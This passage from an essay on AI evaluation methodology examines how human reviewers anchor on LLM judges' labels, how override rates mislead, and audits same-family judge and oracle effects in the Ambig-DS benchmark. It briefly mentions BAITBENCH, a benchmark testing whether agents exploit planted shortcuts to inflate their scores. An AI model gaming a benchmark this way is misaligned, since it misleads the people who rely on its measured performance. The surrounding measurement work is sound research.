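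When Upadhyay and colleagues averaged the scores over all topics, seeing the grades made no such difference (0.87 with the grades, 0.89 without). Anchoring may therefore matter less for a leaderboard than for individual labels. But if a judge favours its own family, averaging will not cancel the errors, because they all help the same agent.

These three experiments have no independent record of the right answers, so they show that reviewers moved towards the model but not how many of its errors they missed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors so that they could count the misses. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. Reviewers caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31%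 of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for which figures count.

For a judge that is wrong on 12% of labels, these detection rates would give an override rate of 9.8% if all its errors were like the mistyped numbers, and 3.7% if they all concerned the rules. The judge would therefore look better if its errors were subtler. Reviewers also changed correct labels. In one case where the figure was right but the rule was difficult, 79% rejected it.

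When Beck and colleagues required reviewers to supply the right number for each figure they rejected, the reviewers rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect. Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors a reviewer would have caught without seeing one.

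There is some evidence against a strong effect. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions and did not seem especially prone to accept them. The size of the effect probably depends on the task. No one in these experiments was asked to review a judge's verdicts on an agent's work.

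### What sighted review is good for

Sighted review can save a lot of time. In the study by Choi and colleagues, three experts worked through an average of 225 words a minute with GPT-4's labels and 96 without, and their individual gains ranged from 18% to 280%. The crowdworkers in the study by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster with suggestions, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

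It also catches plain mistakes, as the 82% for mistyped or invented numbers shows. And it can reveal why a judge goes wrong, whereas a blind label reveals only that the human and the judge disagree. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. Two of its authors read the judge's outputs over several rounds and noticed that the judge did not recognise partial abstention, where an agent blocks the problematic step but completes the safe ones. They revised the evaluation to count this as abstaining.

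A model can also detect something that people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, gives the example of an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The model correctly took it as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the human annotators had missed. The annotators made their own decision before they saw the model's. Deciding first keeps the human label blind and still lets annotators learn from the model, but it saves them no reading time.

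*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which calls uncritical approval the "rubber-stamp effect", proposes a safeguard that takes less work. The evaluator secretly flips some of the judge's labels and counts how many the reviewers correct. If reviewers catch half of the flipped labels and override 6% of the others, the judge's error rate is about 6% / 0.5 = 12%. This estimate is probably too low, because the judge's own errors are more likely than randomly flipped labels to be on hard cases.

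### How the choice of labels changes the rate

Suppose a main judge and a second judge label the same 1,000 outputs. They agree on 900, and 2% of those labels are wrong. They disagree on the other 100, and the main judge is wrong on 40% of those. The table shows what a reviewer who makes no mistakes would report.

| Labels reviewed | Labels changed | Override rate | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
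| The 100 where the judges disagree | 40 | 40% | 18 |
| All 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% | 0 |

Reviewing only the split labels is efficient, since it finds 69% of the errors with a tenth of the work. But the resulting 40% override rate can't be compared with the rate from a random sample. Dividing the 40 changes by all 1,000 labels gives 4%, which is too low because it treats the 900 unread labels as correct.

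The reviewer can estimate the number of errors among the unanimous labels by checking a random sample of them. If the reviewer reads 100 and finds two errors, the estimate is about 18 errors among the 900, and the estimated total is again 58. This total is rough, because the 95% interval for the judge's overall error rate runs from about 4.5% to 10%.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents exploit planted shortcuts to raise their scores, shows why labels need checking even when the judges agree. Its Claude and GPT judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled 31 runs, chosen mainly because they were difficult. Excluding the unclear cases left 25 runs, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them. *BAITBENCH* rightly does not treat this as an estimate of the judges' general accuracy. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25 runs, but both contradicted the human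 label on five of those, which a review of only the split labels would have missed.

Sampling equal numbers of passes and failures also changes the override rate. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, people who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled 225 answers it had passed and 225 it had failed. They rejected 22 of the passes (9.8%) and accepted 9 of the failures (4%). The combined rate of 6.9% applies only to an agent whose answers the judge passes half the time. If the two separate rates held for every agent, correcting the labels would lower a reported score of 80% by 7 points and raise one of 20% by about 1 point.

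### Leniency that an overall rate can hide

In the next example, a Claude judge grades 500 letters from a Claude agent and 500 from a GPT agent, and a reviewer overrides 6% of the judge's labels.

| | Claude agent | GPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score before review | 70% | 70% |
| Changed from pass to fail | 30 | 15 |
| Changed from fail to pass | 0 | 15 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Score after review | 64% | 70% |

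The override rate is 6% overall and for each agent. Only the direction of the overrides shows that the judge was too lenient with the Claude agent. If the reviewer caught only half of each kind of error, the Claude agent's true score is 58% and the real gap between the agents is 12 points, of which the review recovered 6. Sighted review can therefore reduce a family effect but leave much of it in the results.

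Labels from an outside judge on the same letters would help show whether the shared model family caused this leniency. It is also useful to break down override rates by condition, such as runs with and without an oracle, because the judge may make more errors in one of them.

The direction of the overrides can matter more than their rate. In *AgentAbstain*, a majority of the three annotators disagreed with the judge on only 4 of 200 labels, but in all four the judge had wrongly credited the agent with abstaining. In *DynamicMCPBench*, reviewers reversed 26% of the program's verdicts, and 230 of the 256 reversals went from fail to pass. Applying the reversals would raise the pass rate from 53% to 74%. In *SkillForgeBench*, by contrast, the human labels hardly changed the result. Without the written skill instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 met every requirement for the finished work on 28% of tasks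 according to the human, and on 28% and 30% according to two runs of the judge.

Published checks seldom cover enough model families to show whether a judge is lenient towards one of them. Chong and colleagues report human agreement separately for four agents, but all four are GPT models, as is the judge. In one case, GPT-4.1 was agent, judge and simulated user. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, checks its GPT judge only on work by Claude Opus 4.6.

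### Reviewers, intervals and a second reading

A report on overrides should include the sample's size, how it was selected, and whether the reviewers could see the judge's verdict. It should also describe the reviewers' training, since people who do not know the grading rules will miss violations of them. If only one person reads each output, as in *LongDS-Bench*, that person's mistakes count as the judge's.

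A second reviewer can change what an override rate means. In *HealthAdminBench*, two blind reviewers assessed each of 60 results, and 8 of the 120 reviews disagreed with the judge. The reviewers disagreed with each other on four results, and exactly one of them must have contradicted the judge each time, which accounts for four of the eight disagreements. The other four must come from two results where both reviewers rejected the judge's label. There were therefore two clear overrides and four unresolved cases.

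*HealthAdminBench* gives an interval of 87.4% to 97.1% for agreement between the reviewers and the judge, but this treats the 120 reviews as independent when they cover only 60 results. For the two clear overrides in 60 results, the interval is about 1% to 11%. Unresolved cases need their own figure. Kamiński and colleagues checked 200 tool calls that their task descriptions had left out, found 188 unnecessary, and could not decide about 12. They report that counting all 12 as errors would lower the result from 100% to 94%, and disclose that they did the check themselves, without blinding.

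Where full blind review is impractical, a blind second reading of a random subsample can show roughly how many errors the sighted reviewer missed. Suppose a sighted reviewer reads all 1,000 labels in the library benchmark and correctly changes 60. A second person labels 200 of the letters without seeing any earlier label, and the two reviewers settle their differences by checking the library's records. They find that 12 of the 200 labels were still wrong after the first review. The judge's error rate was therefore about 12%, the sum of the 6% that the first reviewer corrected and an estimated 6% that remained, with a 95% interval of roughly 9.5% to 16%. The report can give the agents' scores before review, after review, and with an estimated correction for the remaining errors.

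## One published audit examined line by line

In May 2026, Stoisser and colleagues published Ambig-DS, a data-science benchmark that uses Claude models as oracle and judge and includes a Claude model among its agents. They checked whether this overlap had distorted their results, and their audit includes most of the checks described so far.

### The benchmark and its Claude models

Ambig-DS takes existing machine-learning tasks and removes one piece of information from each. The Target suite has 51 tasks from DSBench, a benchmark of prediction tasks that use data in tables, and hides which column the agent should predict. The Objective suite has 61 tasks from MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle, and hides how the competition scores predictions.

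In one Target task, the model must predict the number of bicycles rented per hour. The ambiguous version renames the correct column to `val_1` and adds `val_2`, an artificial column with the same spread of values. Gemini 3 Flash guessed that the columns counted two kinds of customer and predicted their sum, which lowered its score from 0.937 to 0.692. When the model could ask a question, the oracle named the correct column and the score returned to 0.937.

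In an Objective task about online requests for free pizza, the scoring rule rewards probabilities that rank successful requests above unsuccessful ones. Without information about this rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only zeros and ones, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. With the oracle's help, it reached 0.609.

Each of the five agents attempts every task in three conditions: with the full description, with the ambiguous one, and with the ambiguous one plus the chance to ask a single question of up to 50 words before it starts modelling. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

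| Agent | Target: full | Target: ambiguous | Target: with question | Objective: full | Objective: ambiguous | Objective: with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
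| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Claude models play three roles besides agent. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the ambiguous descriptions and helped check them. A Claude Haiku model is the oracle. It has a record of the missing facts, answers in one or two short sentences, and gives a fixed refusal to any question outside its subject. A Claude Haiku model is also the judge.

The original DSBench and MLE-bench evaluators calculate the scores in the table, so the judge does not affect them. The judge mainly labels what went wrong in the Objective suite. Given the agent's whole run and the true scoring rule, it classifies whether the agent pursued the intended objective, pursued another one, submitted something degenerate (such as a copied baseline file), or produced nothing valid. The label is the majority result of five calls, and a person reviews it. A judge-family effect could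 distort the account of how agents fail, but not the size of their score losses. An oracle-family effect could also distort the scores in the condition with a question.

### What the audit reports

| Check | Published result |
|---|---|
| Agreement among five calls to the Claude judge (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.78 |
| Majority labels that the human reviewer changed | 5.9% |
| Agreement between the Claude and GPT-5.4 majority labels (Cohen's kappa) | 0.74, with shares of each label within 4 points |
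| Claude agent's gain from asking, Target, with Claude and then GPT-5.4 as oracle | +0.20, then +0.18 |
| The same gain, Objective | +0.03, then +0.03 |
| Agreement with the final decision to keep or reject a task | Claude 85%, GPT 80%, Gemini 81% |

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the hypothesis of "same-family inflation". However, they acknowledge as a limitation that effects of the oracle's family and of Claude's part in writing the tasks "cannot be fully ruled out".

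### The judge's labels

The paper calls the 0.78 "inter-judge agreement", but all five calls went to the same Claude judge, so it measures the judge's agreement with itself and can't reveal a preference for Claude agents. It does support the modest claim Stoisser and colleagues draw from it, that the majority labels don't depend on one noisy call.

The kappa also covers four labels, although the judge's instructions list six. One of the six is for a sound model whose submission has the wrong form, as in the pizza task. The paper does not explain how six labels became four. If labels were merged, the kappa does not count disagreements between them.

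The paper gives no denominator for the 5.9%. According to the paper, a reviewer "spot-checked the majority labels for all" Objective runs, which could mean every label or a sample from every part of the suite. Five agents on 61 tasks make 610 runs in the two ambiguous conditions, or 915 with the full descriptions included. The 5.9% could therefore be 36 of 610, 54 of 915 or, if the reviewer checked only a sample, something like 6 of 102. The 95% interval is about 4% to 8% with 610 labels and 3% to 12% with 102. The reviewer could see the existing labels while checking them, so the rate probably understates the judge's errors. The paper also doesn't report which way the labels changed or give a separate rate for the Claude agent.

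According to Stoisser and colleagues, none of the overrides moved a cell of their results (one agent's share of one label in one condition) by more than two percentage points. A single override changes one run in 61, or 1.6 points, so the claim is uninformative if it is about overrides taken one at a time. It is informative if it is about the combined effect of the overrides on each cell, because each cell could then shift by at most one run. If the reviewer changed 36 labels across the ten combinations of agent and condition, at most two changes per combination, or 20 in all, could remain uncancelled, and at least 16 must have been offset by others. That would be good evidence against a one-sided judge, and a table of labels before and after review would show whether it is true.

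The comparison with GPT-5.4 as judge is the most useful check of the labels, because the GPT judge regraded all the Objective runs under the same instructions. To see what a kappa of 0.74 means here, the agreement expected by chance has to come from the published label shares. Over the two ambiguous conditions, 66.1% of the 610 runs have the label for the intended objective, 6.4% that for another objective, 23.0% are degenerate and 4.6% are invalid or ran out of time. If the GPT judge used the labels at similar rates,

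$$p_e \approx 0.661^2 + 0.064^2 + 0.230^2 + 0.046^2 \approx 0.495$$

and the share of runs that the two judges label differently is

$$(1-\kappa)(1-p_e) = 0.26 \times 0.505 \approx 0.13$$

That is about 80 of the 610 runs, or eight for each agent in each condition. If no cell moves by more than 4 points, each can have moved by no more than two runs, so at least four of the eight disagreements must offset one another. The judges differ on individual runs much more than the small shifts in the averages suggest.

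The disagreements cancel out a little more than chance would predict. If eight disagreements all concern the same two labels and each is equally likely to go either way, the cell changes by more than two runs 29% of the time, so two or three of the ten combinations should have exceeded the limit by chance. The wording may explain this. The appendix applies the 4-point limit to the whole table of labels, but the main text applies it only to "misframing", the share of runs that pursued another objective, which is zero for four of the five agents once they can ask. If the limit covers only this label, the shares of intended and degenerate runs may have changed by more than 4 points.

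The two kappas also don't show how much of the 13% is due to family. By the same arithmetic, a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78 means that two calls to the Claude judge differ on about 11% of runs. Majority voting removes nearly all of this noise if it is spread evenly over all runs, but hardly any if it comes from a fifth of the runs, on which the judge is equally likely to give either verdict. Two separate panels of five Claude calls could therefore disagree on almost no runs or on as many as 11%. Without knowing that rate, readers can't distinguish a difference between Claude and GPT from a difference between two Claude panels.

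The audit does not cover all of the judge's work. In both suites, a model also labelled whether agents noticed the ambiguity and whether they mentioned it in their final answer. These labels support a central claim of the paper, that agents almost never tell the user which assumption they made (at most 4% of runs), but the audit reports no override rate or GPT comparison for them. A model also sorted the questions that agents asked, and this can be partly checked because each question leaves a file. The judge's share of runs without questions matches the files for 18 of the 20 published combinations. For GPT-5.4 Nano on fully described Objective tasks, the share is 13% based on the files and 21% in the judge's table, which may be a copying error.

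### The construction of the tasks

Stoisser and colleagues screened 149 candidate tasks and kept 112. They then had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apply the same four criteria, such as whether at least two readings of the task remain plausible, and compared each model's verdicts with the final human decisions.

The models agreed with the humans on which tasks to keep in 80 to 85% of cases, but a model that kept every candidate would have agreed on 112 of 149, or 75%. The paper doesn't report how many candidates each model kept. If each kept three quarters, as the humans did, the kappas would be about 0.60 for Claude, 0.46 for GPT and 0.49 for Gemini, which is moderate agreement at best. GPT-5.4 agreed with the humans in only 71% of cases on whether the missing information would change what a competent solver does.

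Claude's lead of 4 or 5 points amounts to about seven candidates. It isn't necessarily favouritism, since Claude had helped to verify the candidates before the humans decided, and its opinions may have influenced their decisions. A more important limit, which Stoisser and colleagues point out, is that the three models judged candidates Claude had written, so the check can't show which tasks a GPT or Gemini model would have proposed.

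The scores show no sign that Claude's authorship helped the Claude agent by making the ambiguities easier to resolve, though one Claude agent can't settle the matter. When the description became ambiguous, the agent lost 0.24 on the Target suite, more than any other agent except GPT-5.4. On the Objective suite it lost 0.04, the same as two other agents.

### The oracle swap

The oracle swap reran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the condition with a question, using GPT-5.4 as the oracle. The ambiguous condition has no oracle, so its score did not change. The drop in the gain from 0.20 to 0.18 therefore comes entirely from the average Target score, which fell from 0.52 to 0.50.

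This is a very small change. As the Target, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.58 on average when it used the right column after asking and 0.10 when it used the wrong one. If two runs switched from the right column to the wrong one, the average over 51 tasks would fall by 0.02.

But neither the swapped result nor the shift has an interval. The original gain of 0.20 has a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.31, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.40 across tasks. Two sets of runs that both have an oracle should differ less than that. If the standard deviation of their difference is 0.30, the interval for the shift is about ±0.08, so the true fall could be as large as 0.10, half of the gain. The evidence is even weaker for the Objective suite, where the gain is 0.03 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.06. A true shift as large as that gain could easily appear as no change, and rounding to two decimals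 alone could hide almost a third of it.

The published label shares convert almost exactly to whole numbers of tasks, as they would if each agent made one run per task and condition. The *MLE-bench* instructions recommend running every evaluation at least three times with different seeds.

The swap also changes the oracle's capability. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* ranks that model 109th of 240 on a general index of capability, while Stoisser and colleagues class GPT-5.4 as a frontier model. If GPT-5.4 helped every agent by 0.05 more than the Claude oracle does, a fall of 0.02 for the Claude agent would conceal a family effect of 0.07. This can't be checked because the swap included only one agent.

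Even the identity of the original oracle is uncertain. The paper names it as Claude Haiku 4.6 and the agent as Claude Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the releases shown in its *Claude Haiku 5.5* both include Haiku 4.5 and no Haiku 4.6. The version number may be a mistake. If so, the agent was asking questions of its own model, and any benefit would be an own-model effect, which would be little evidence about Claude models in general.

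The paper also doesn't report how often the oracle was right. The oracle's instructions for the Target suite tell it, partly in capitals, not to answer `val_1` by default, which suggests that an earlier version did. An oracle that always answered `val_1` would have been right on 31 of the 51 tasks in the released list.

### Better evidence in the main results

The ordinary scores provide the strongest argument against a large oracle-family effect. The full description contains everything the oracle could reveal, so each agent's full score measures how well it does when it needs no help. If sharing a family with the oracle helps, the Claude agent should come closer to its full score than the other agents come to theirs.

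Claude Haiku 4.5 does not consistently end closer to its full score than the unrelated agents do. On the Target suite, Claude with a question scores 0.04 below its full score, while the two Gemini agents are 0.02 and 0.04 below, GPT-5.4 Nano is 0.04 below, and GPT-5.4 is 0.09 below. On the Objective suite, Claude is 0.01 below and the other four are between 0.00 and 0.01 below. The unrelated agents got nearly all the available benefit, and the Claude agent had little room to do better. This comparison can't separate the oracle's help from each agent's skill at asking, and it is as noisy as the rest of the scores, but it uses all five agents, while the swap uses only one.

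Stoisser and colleagues also report that, for each of the four agents that are not Claude models, ambiguity lowered the score and asking a question raised it, in both suites and with p-values below 0.05. Sharing a model family with the oracle can't explain a gain by a Gemini or GPT agent. Neither family effect therefore undermines the benchmark's main finding about scores, however one judges the audit.

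### A jump that the scores do not show

The labels on the Objective suite look different. The next table shows how many of the 61 runs had the intended-objective label and how many had the degenerate-submission label, calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Intended: ambiguous | Intended: with question | Degenerate: ambiguous | Degenerate: with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 | 51 | 7 | 7 |
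| GPT-5.4 Nano | 23 | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 58 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44 | 48 | 5 | 7 |

With the Claude oracle, the Claude agent's share of runs with the intended objective rises 41 points, from 54% to 95%. The other agents gain between 7 and 16 points. The four unrelated agents together have 62 degenerate runs without a question and 62 with one. Stoisser and colleagues summarise the results by saying that asking cures misframing but not degenerate submissions, which is wrong for the Claude agent, whose degenerate runs fall from 13 to 3.

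One would expect this pattern from a family effect, but the audit does not discuss it. The Claude agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all asked a question on every ambiguous task in this suite, so the Claude agent's readiness to ask does not explain the pattern.

One possible explanation is that the Claude judge was lenient and passed poor work. If the 33 runs that already had the intended objective kept their average score of 0.40, the 25 additional runs averaged only about 0.10, which is what Claude's runs with the wrong objective had scored.

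The tasks may simply be hard, though. With the full description, Claude averaged 0.27 over all 61 tasks. If it again averaged 0.40 on the same 33 tasks, it averaged about 0.12 on the other 28, even though it knew the objective. On such tasks, a correct label is compatible with a low score. Leniency is also an unlikely explanation if the 4-point limit applies to every label, because Claude's gain under the GPT judge would then be at least 33 points, and no other agent's could exceed 24.

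An oracle-family effect is harder to rule out. The oracle may have given the Claude agent clearer answers or fewer refusals, and the paper does not report refusals by agent. There is more room for such differences in the Objective suite, where an answer can cover the name of the scoring rule, its direction and the form of the submission, than in the Target suite, where the useful answer is usually one column name.

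The oracle swap should have tested this, but Stoisser and colleagues report only scores for it, and the scores barely reflect Claude's 41-point gain in intended runs. If the swap had cut that gain to 10 points, the average for the others, the gain in score would have fallen by only about 0.02, too little to distinguish from noise. The unchanged score gain of +0.03 is therefore almost no evidence about the labels.

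There may be nothing to explain if Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom submits a degenerate file when it knows the scoring rule, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro often do so regardless. Their scores with a question match their scores with the full descriptions, which fits this account. I think it is the most likely one, but it depends on the label shares for the full descriptions, which the paper doesn't report.

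### The runs that would settle it

The easiest test is to have both judges label the 61 existing Objective outputs with GPT-5.4 as oracle, which needs no new runs. If Claude's share of runs with the intended objective stayed near 95%, the oracle's family would not explain the jump. If it fell to 65%, the 30-point gap would have an interval of about ±13 points, so a single set of runs would be enough to detect it. Labeling the runs with full descriptions would show how often each agent submits a degenerate file when nothing is missing.

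Calling the Claude judge five more times on each of the 610 runs would supply the missing baseline for the kappa of 0.74. Breaking down the counts behind that kappa by agent would show whether the disagreements about Claude's runs are mostly in the same direction.

Measuring the oracle-family effect on scores does require new runs. Gemini 3 Flash is the natural second agent alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, since it is unrelated to either oracle and already has a complete set of runs with the Claude oracle. Running both agents three times with each oracle on all 112 tasks takes 2 × 2 × 3 × 112 = 1,344 runs. At the paper's estimate of about an hour per run, this would take less than half the roughly 2,970 hours the whole benchmark took.

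This would still not detect a small effect. If the shifts on single tasks have a standard deviation of 0.30, and all of that variation is noise between runs, three repeats narrow the interval for one agent's shift on the Target suite from ±0.08 to ±0.05. The interval for the difference between two agents would then be about ±0.07. An effect a third the size of Claude's gain would be barely detectable, and detecting anything much smaller would require more tasks or more repeats.

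Testing the Claude agent with GPT-5.4 Nano as oracle could help separate the effect of the oracle's strength from that of its family, because Nano, like Haiku, is a small model. For the Target suite, stored answers would be a better solution, as in HiL-Bench, because an agent there needs only a column name. A person could check in an afternoon whether the oracle had matched all 51 questions correctly.
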